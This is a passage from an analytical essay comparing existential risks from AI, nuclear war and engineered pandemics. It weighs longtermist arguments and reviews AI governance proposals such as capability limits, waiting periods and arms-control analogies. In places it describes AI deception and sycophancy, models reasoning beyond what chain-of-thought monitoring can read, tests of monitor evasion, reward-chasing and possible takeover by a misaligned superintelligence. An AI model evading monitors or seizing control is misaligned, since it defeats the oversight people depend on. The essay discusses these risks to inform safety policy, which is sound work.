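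AI may also change how likely the other dangers are. Suppose 100 groups are able to cause an engineered pandemic, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk is about 1 per cent. If AI increased the number of groups to 1,000, each with the same chance, the risk would rise to about 9.5 per cent. If AI also helped governments stop nine attempts in ten, through better detection and faster vaccines, the risk would fall back to about 1 per cent. A year in which attackers had better AI but defenders had not yet installed their protections could be very dangerous.

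AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it never controlled a weapon. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* lists AI among the technologies with destabilising effects. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to be able to strike back. If a country feared that AI would soon let a rival find its submarines, it might put more weapons on alert, or attack before it lost the ability to retaliate. It might have a similar motive if it expected the rival to reach superintelligence first. A false belief about the rival's progress could be enough to prompt these actions, so better communication between governments would reduce the danger even if AI advanced just as fast.

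A superintelligence that people controlled might greatly reduce the dangers of nuclear war and engineered pathogens, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for not waiting too long to build one. But the benefit would come only after the most dangerous part of the transition, while the extra risks from AI-assisted weapons and international rivalry could come before it.

Nuclear war and pandemics would affect AI in turn. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. It would probably also destroy chip factories and data centres, delaying superintelligence, perhaps by decades. The delay would make the world safer from AI only if the survivors built it more carefully, but they might trust their rivals even less than before the war.

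## How much survival should count

How nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI rank as threats depends partly on how much worse it is for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. Philosophers who think survival should override nearly everything else consider the difference enormous, because they count the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

### Parfit's three outcomes

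In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes his explanation that Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

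With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. Someone who counts only those deaths should find the difference between peace and the first war 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. Parfit's answer therefore depends on counting the people who would have lived later.

More people agree with his answer when they think about the future. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, 23 per cent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked them to suppose that life would become much better than it is today.

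Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors would eventually recover fully. Alexandrie and Eden question this in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*. Suppose the population after the war never exceeded a tenth of what it would otherwise have been. The war would then prevent at least nine tenths of all future lives, and killing the survivors too would prevent at most the remaining tenth. Such a lasting loss seems unlikely, since the 80 million survivors would be roughly as many people as were alive three thousand years ago, and the population has grown a hundredfold since then. But it could happen if the war permanently ruined the soil or the climate.

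### The size of the future

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives. If minds could run on computers, the number would be about 10^29 lives a second.

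Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should put safety first, even though these figures seem to give them a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up at most about 1 per cent of the time available. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would offset that loss.

He reaches a similar conclusion in his 2013 paper, assuming that humans never leave Earth. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives about a century, there could be 10,000 trillion more lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

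Bostrom used this to derive a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

Maxipok takes no account of how good the OK outcome is. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, gives the hypothetical example of a world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from terrorism but make the whole future 5 per cent worse by entrenching authoritarian control. If an undamaged future is worth 100, the average value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, but under Maxipok the government is still the better choice because it removes the extinction risk.

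The rule would be safer if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best one possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good but not care about it, or choose never to find out.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the broader claim that the effects of our actions on the far future matter more than their other effects. They define the far future as roughly everything more than a century away. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least a trillion trillion, but they also test their argument on a "restricted" estimate of 100 trillion, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years.

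Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen work would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. Each $100 would then save 100 lives on average, even on the restricted estimate. On that estimate, their examples of asteroid detection and pandemic prevention save fewer lives per dollar than bednets, so the case for spending on the far future depends on AI. They acknowledge that no hard data support their figures for AI.

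### Why a constant risk shrinks the future

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully. He objects in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a high risk of extinction makes the future shorter, and therefore makes surviving this century less valuable.

Suppose each century of human life is worth *v*, and humanity has the same risk *r* of dying out in every century. Let *S* be the value of surviving this century, including everything that follows. Then:

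*S* = *v* + (1 − *r*)*S*, so *S* = *v*/*r*.

Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *r*, so it adds *r* × *v*/*r* = *v*.

Eliminating this century's risk gains one century's worth of value, however high the risk is. If the risk is 20 per cent, surviving the century is worth five centuries of value, and eliminating the risk gains a fifth of that. If the risk is 1 per cent, surviving is worth 100 centuries, and the gain is a hundredth of that.

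If people can reduce the risk of extinction by only a fixed number of percentage points, their work is less valuable when the risk is higher. Cutting one century's risk by 0.1 percentage points adds half a year to humanity's expected survival if the risk is 20 per cent in every century, but 50 years if it is 0.2 per cent.

Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to his opponents. If later centuries become steadily more valuable, so that the hundredth is worth 100 times as much as the first, cutting a 20 per cent risk this century by a tenth is worth half a century at today's value. If people could somehow remove nine tenths of the risk in every future century, they would gain 45 centuries, which is a lot but far less than Bostrom's figures suggest.

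The objection greatly reduces Bostrom's estimate for Earth. With a billion people alive at a time, a century contains about a billion lives. If the risk were always 20 per cent per century, surviving this century would be worth five billion lives instead of 10,000 trillion. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would save 50 lives on average, not 100 million. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he thinks leading models exaggerate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude because they leave out important factors.

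A constant risk has much the same effect as discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they come. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, all future years together count for only as much as one century at full weight. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount would defeat their argument, but most moral philosophers think a person's date of birth should not affect how much they matter. Thorstad's objection avoids that dispute because it allows later lives to matter as much as ours. They still count for little in the calculation because they will probably never be lived.

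### The time of perils

The result changes greatly if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every century after that. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth a tenth of that, or 1,000 centuries. If the risk were 20 per cent in every later century too, the same cut would be worth half a century.

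Anyone who thinks that the present risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value therefore needs what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls a time of perils. The danger must be high now but soon fall very low. Thorstad calculates what it is worth to cut this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent if the dangerous period lasts for different lengths of time. His results, in centuries of human life, are:

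| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

A long dangerous period removes nearly all the value, because humanity probably won't survive to the end of it. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

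Thorstad is not convinced by the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how that would make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a misaligned superintelligence that controlled Earth could probably reach Mars too. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine built to push asteroids away from Earth could be used to push one towards it.

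However, he sets aside the argument that matters most for the singularity, that AI itself could end the time of perils. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives some reasons why it might. A civilisation with fully developed technology would have few dangerous inventions left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could foresee threats and plan against them. Shulman also expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, according to the EA Forum's *Time of perils*.

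At an extinction risk of 0.01 per cent per century, humanity would last a million years on average. To keep the risk that low, a superintelligence and all its successors would have to stay aligned throughout. Rival superintelligences might threaten each other. A single superintelligence strong enough to suppress every danger could also enforce a permanent dictatorship.

The future can count heavily even if these doubts remain. If the risk has a 10 per cent chance of falling to 0.01 per cent after this century, and otherwise stays at 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth about 100 centuries on average. If the chance is 1 per cent, the cut is worth about ten centuries. To keep the value close to half a century, Thorstad would need to show that a lasting fall in risk is very unlikely, and he doesn't try to show this for AI in his paper.

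### Small chances of vast value

In that last calculation, a 1 per cent chance of a safe future outweighs everything else. Critics call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of vast benefits decide what people should do. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a million trillion. The gamble saves a million people on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody.

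Their own main estimate is open to this criticism. A 0.01 per cent chance that people fill the Milky Way would by itself add 10^32 expected lives, far more than all the likelier futures combined.

It is hard to reject such gambles without accepting something else that seems wrong. Greaves and MacAskill cite an argument by Beckstead and Thomas, which a series of offers can illustrate. The first offer saves a million people for certain. Each later offer multiplies the chance of success by 0.99 and doubles the number of people it would save. Every step looks like an improvement, but after 1,375 steps the chance is only one in a million. Someone who prefers the first offer to the last must reject at least one step, and may have to say that no number of extra lives could make up for a slightly smaller chance.

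Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities may not be tiny for society as a whole. On their figures, $1 billion of work on AI has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is ten times the one-in-a-million risk of death that people guard against when they wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles. But a single donor who gave $10,000 would have only about a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill list fanaticism among the weakest points of their case.

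This objection weakens arguments that depend on settling the galaxy. It has much less force against the claim that governments should reduce a risk of several per cent, such as the one Christiano estimates for the next three years.

### People who will never exist

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not deprived of anything, so extinction is bad for the people it kills but not for the generations it prevents. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, on this view, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each living person. He considered that a terrible loss, but comparable to the losses from poverty and disease. The loss would be much greater if a singularity could lengthen people's lives enormously, though that would also give them a reason to hurry toward one.

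Greaves and MacAskill respond that superintelligence affects how well future beings live, as well as whether they exist. Vast numbers of people or conscious machines might still exist after an AI takeover, or if a dictator used AI to make their rule permanent. Preventing those outcomes would make future lives better.

A strict defender of the person-affecting view could answer that a different future would contain different individuals, so nobody in particular would be better off. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the same is true of climate policy, which changes who meets whom and which children they have. Few people think this removes the duty to limit warming.

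That is a good reason to care about the far future, but it does not show that extinction is uniquely bad. Someone who cares how well future generations live, but not whether they exist, has more long-term reason to fear a permanent dictatorship than extinction.

Extinction might still be bad for reasons other than the loss of future lives. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, thinks we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project that includes science, art and the search for a more just society. Extinction would end that project and defeat the hopes of many people now alive. This reason does not depend on how many people would live in the future, so it does not support the claim that survival matters millions of times more than anything else.

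### Whether AI successors would count

Human extinction might not end everything of value if AI systems outlived us. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe allows for this, because by "humanity" he means intelligent life that began on Earth, not only the biological species. He thinks it might be very good for our descendants to turn into something else, and that permanently preventing this could be an existential catastrophe.

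But a superintelligence that replaced us could also create a worthless future. Bostrom describes a rich and capable civilisation of machines without consciousness, with nobody to enjoy the wealth. Or the machines might be conscious but unhappy. A system that took over to pursue the wrong goals would have no particular reason to make its successors' lives good.

Uncertainty about the value of a future left to machines makes extinction through AI less bad in the long term, but not by much. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the machines' future would be as good as ours, and that it would otherwise be worth nothing. The expected loss of future value would then be 70 per cent of the loss from extinction through a pathogen, which would leave no successors. The eight billion people alive now would lose just as much either way.

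### The case from people now alive

Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a thousand would save, on average, eight million of the people now alive, so the case for a large effort doesn't depend on counting future generations.

Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument for the United States government, using the method its agencies ordinarily use to judge safety rules. They estimate what citizens will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. The Department of Transportation uses values from about $7 million to $16.5 million per life saved.

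Shulman and Thornley estimate that each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying within a decade in a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people and is caused by AI, a pandemic or nuclear war. They propose spending up to $400 billion over the decade on measures such as vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They assume this would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7 per cent a year for ten years, leaving $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

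The result depends on the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which is their judgement. If the programme reduced the risk by only 0.05 points, it would cost more than it was worth. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about one in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument partly because they think the longtermist one would justify too much. If preventing future generations from existing is an overwhelming loss, governments should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They might have to cut pensions and medical care, or hold back useful technologies that carry only a slight danger, and voters would reject such policies.

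They also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of what longtermists want, because governments have neglected the cheapest and most effective measures. Later measures reduce the risk by less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

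Longtermists would also pay for refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should build them if citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. If each American paid $5 a year, this would raise $1.65 billion a year.

Cost-benefit analysis can show that a programme is worth its price, but not that it should come first. Assuming each catastrophe would kill five billion people, the $400 billion programme would save five million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 a life. Bednets save a life for $4,000, so a donor who counted every living person equally would buy bednets first.

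AI safety work may pass even this harder test. If the cost per life stayed the same, $10 billion spent on bednets could save 2.5 million people. To save as many living people, AI safety work would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low figures imply a reduction about a third as large, but they assume a risk of only 0.1 per cent. If the risk is 3 per cent and the same money removes the same proportion of it, AI safety work saves almost ten times as many living people as bednets.

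## Whether action now can change the outcome

The comparison between AI safety and bednets assumes that money spent on AI safety reduces the danger. Working on an enormous danger can still be a poor use of effort, either because plenty of people already work on it or because nobody knows what would help.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time, judge a problem by three criteria. Scale is how much good solving it would do. Neglectedness is how little money and work it gets now, which matters because the first people to work on a problem usually find the best opportunities. Tractability is how much of the problem would be solved if people increased their effort by a given proportion.

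Suppose a possible war has an expected death toll of 100 million and people spend $10 billion a year to prevent it, while a dangerous machine has an expected toll of 40 million and gets $200 million a year. If doubling the spending on either danger would cut its expected deaths by 1 per cent, saving a life would cost $10,000 for the war and $500 for the machine. The next dollar would therefore do more good against the machine, even though the war is the bigger problem. If doubling the spending on the machine cut its expected deaths by only 0.01 per cent, saving a life there would cost $50,000, and the next dollar would do more good against the war.

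A problem may get little money because nobody knows how to solve it, so neglectedness alone is not enough reason to prioritize it. People may rely on it anyway because it is easier to measure than tractability.

### Who already works on each danger

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons calculated that the nine nuclear states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Whether that money makes nuclear war less likely depends on how well deterrence works. Charitable foundations gave less than $50 million a year to nuclear security around 2020, and the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest donors, has since stopped funding the field. Governments also pay for diplomats and inspectors, so the problem is less neglected than it would appear from foundation grants alone.

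Governments spend billions of dollars a year on vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring, much of which would also help against an engineered pathogen. They spend very little on stopping one another from making biological weapons. The office that supports the treaty banning them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has about four staff.

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, some 600 of them on technical problems. That figure is probably too low now. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* says the company has already moved more than 100. Either way, one company's transfers equal about a tenth of McAleese's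 total. Meanwhile, AI companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined, according to Chan and colleagues' paper for GovAI. The effort to make AI safe is still small compared with the effort to make it more capable.

The three dangers differ more in how easily they can be reduced. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than four fifths since the 1980s, so agreements can work, but a donor has little influence over the presidents who would have to sign the next one. Pathogens may be the most tractable danger, because vaccines, cleaner indoor air and checks on orders for synthetic DNA protect against many diseases at once, and none of them requires an attacker's cooperation. Nobody can test a remedy for the danger from superintelligence on an actual superintelligence.

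### Whether today's alignment research would still apply

If MIRI's researchers are right that present techniques won't work on a superintelligence, most current alignment research has little direct value. The main hope is that these techniques need to work only on the next generation of AI, which could then help researchers align the one after.

AI systems have begun to do some of this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, as people would have to supervise an AI cleverer than themselves. Anthropic reports that after 800 hours of work the agents had closed 97 per cent of the gap between their starting point and a model trained on correct answers. This cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that price, $48 million would buy as many hours as 1,100 people work in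 a year, so the number of researchers may soon be a poor measure of how neglected the work is.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the method to ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules). The agents devised training methods and data to raise small open models' scores on public safety tests without making the models much less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

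Anthropic gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to work on the same tests. Their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the safety gap and the researchers closed 20 per cent. Eight hours is very little time for research, so this is better evidence that the agents are fast and cheap than that they have better ideas. Still, giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

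These failures are easy for agents to work on because every attempt gets a score. An agent can try a method, see whether the score improves and try again, and a failed attempt harms nobody. A system that behaves well only because it is still weak would get a good score from the start, so the agents would have nothing to improve. Somebody also had to recognise each failure and design a test for it before the agents could begin. The TASTE test suggested that AI is much worse at that kind of judgement.

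The result on larger models is encouraging, but a superintelligence may be much further away. Reaching a model 10,000 times larger would take about six 4.7-fold increases in size. If a method had a 95 per cent chance of still working after each increase, it would have a 74 per cent chance of working after all six. With an 80 per cent chance per increase, that falls to 26 per cent. Size is also only a rough guide to ability, and people might not be able to correct a failure at the last increase.

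Some current methods are already becoming less reliable. Companies monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tests of behaviour may stay reliable for longer. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, test environments that seem realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, but in a recent study the models that did better on a test also tended to do better in real use.

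In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says he expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment, but probably too slowly to keep up with the fastest progress that AI could make in pretraining. If he is right, policies that allow time for technical work would make it much more likely to succeed.

### Watching, slowing and preparing for an explosion

Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that Chan and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, set out three priorities for governments, starting with visibility. Companies use their newest systems internally before outsiders see them, and existing reporting rules either don't cover this use properly or don't specify what companies must report. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide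 spending between people, experiments and AI workers. The spending figures would help economists estimate whether returns to research are high enough for an intelligence explosion. Independent auditors or officials could check the reports, perhaps while based at the companies, as American nuclear inspectors are at power stations.

Governments could constrain an intelligence explosion by limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, or by making further development conditional on safety measures. They could require companies to run automated research on networks cut off from the internet, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. Chan and colleagues also want countries to share reports of incidents and negotiate agreements on dangerous systems, so that fear of a rival's progress doesn't lead to war.

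Their third priority is to prepare society. Governments would write emergency plans for a loss of control over AI or mass unemployment, and pay for better medical defences against pathogens designed with AI. Citizens and courts would get AI systems good enough to detect unlawful uses of AI by the government. Such safeguards can take years to establish, so people cannot leave them to a superintelligence.

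The main weakness is that Chan and colleagues list options without settling the hard details, such as how strict a limit should be or which companies it should cover. They also warn that a government could misuse these powers to slow every company except a favoured one. The case for visibility is the strongest, because the information would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion came. At present, getting that information depends on companies' goodwill. Anthropic had to let METR in before METR could find that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

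### Prohibiting superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100,000 other people have signed it. The signatures are evidence that many people want a ban, but the statement doesn't specify who would check that developers had stopped, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

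Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but the US Congress has not passed it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes it as a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. According to the magazine Reason, it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. That department would presumably enforce the law.

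A ban needs something like the precursor traits, because regulators cannot wait until a superintelligence exists, but these traits are also the bill's main weakness. If they are too broad, the law bans useful systems that already exist, which is Reason's objection. A company could go past traits that are too narrow before anyone noticed, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly in training. An American law also wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

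### Limiting capability

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a less drastic policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which companies would raise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They add that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other companies were being as careful.

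They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 50 per cent, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 0.69 in this example. A lower score means better prediction. Pachocki reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can monitor AI better, for example with a method that replaces reading its chain of thought.

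There may be little time to agree. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's data but objects that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives the figures he uses, in which capability is a score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

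| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

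Companies could also cheat by making a capable model score badly on the perplexity test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, so it looks extremely weak. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

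Companies can keep making progress during a limit and apply it when the limit ends, which is harder to deal with. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year on a capability index, ten of them from better algorithms. If a limit holds back its models for a year but its researchers keep improving the algorithms, the company could gain those ten points almost at once when the limit ends. It would then be only five points behind, a delay of about four months. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict work on algorithms too.

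They still support OpenAI's proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. OpenAI doesn't name one, which is a more serious problem than the choice of measure. Auditors could later replace a bad measure, but without auditors even a good measure would depend on each company's honesty.

### Making each generation wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a full pause but wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January.

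A waiting period would set a minimum time between generations of AI. Even if AI did everything else instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. If each were 50 per cent more capable than the last, capability would rise about fivefold. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations and a rise of almost 38,000-fold. The longer wait would do far more to prevent an intelligence explosion, while barely affecting a company that already spends many months on each model. But companies could keep using older models for research during the wait, or split a big improvement into small ones that didn't trigger the rule.

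Under Amodei's proposals, government-approved testers and outside evaluators with almost the same access as employees would check what companies do. On Anthropic's voluntary measures, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date for the delayed training run and won't see the new one. Anthropic itself also decides which research is exempt from the 14-day rule as safety work.

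### Which arms treaties AI resembles

Nuclear treaties worked largely because they limited things that inspectors could count. Missile silos, bombers and submarines are large enough for satellites to see. From the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union also inspected each other's bases, and New START later allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are hard to hide. Even so, New START limited only deployed warheads, because those in storage are much harder to verify.

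The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. A laboratory can use the same equipment and organisms for vaccines and for weapons, and remove the evidence quickly. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies have similar secrets, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show.

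Training the largest AI models resembles the nuclear case because it takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres whose power use is hard to conceal. Research on algorithms resembles biology because a small team can do it and copy the results in seconds. A data centre can also switch from answering customers' questions to running automated AI research overnight, and an inspector could not detect the change by counting its chips.

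Better algorithms also weaken the nuclear comparison every year. If they reduce the computing power a model needs by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 3,700 in three years. If the factor is ten, it will take 100. Rules based on computing power already miss important systems. California's law on advanced AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less.

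A treaty on AI may also have to catch smaller violations. A country that hid ten extra missiles gained little when each side had thousands, but one hidden project could start a software intelligence explosion. Countries have an unusually strong motive to cheat because a superintelligence would be far more useful to them than a biological weapon that might infect their own people.

The United States could slow its AI development without a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the United States would probably keep its lead, which addresses the fear of losing a race. But an American slowdown wouldn't prevent superintelligence,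 because Chinese companies could still build it later unless they slowed down too.

An agreement to limit the largest training runs would be easier to verify now than in a few years. A ban on automated research would require tools that can check what chips are doing without revealing companies' secrets. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund such tools before a treaty requires them. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles took about six years to negotiate, even though inspectors already knew how to count missiles.
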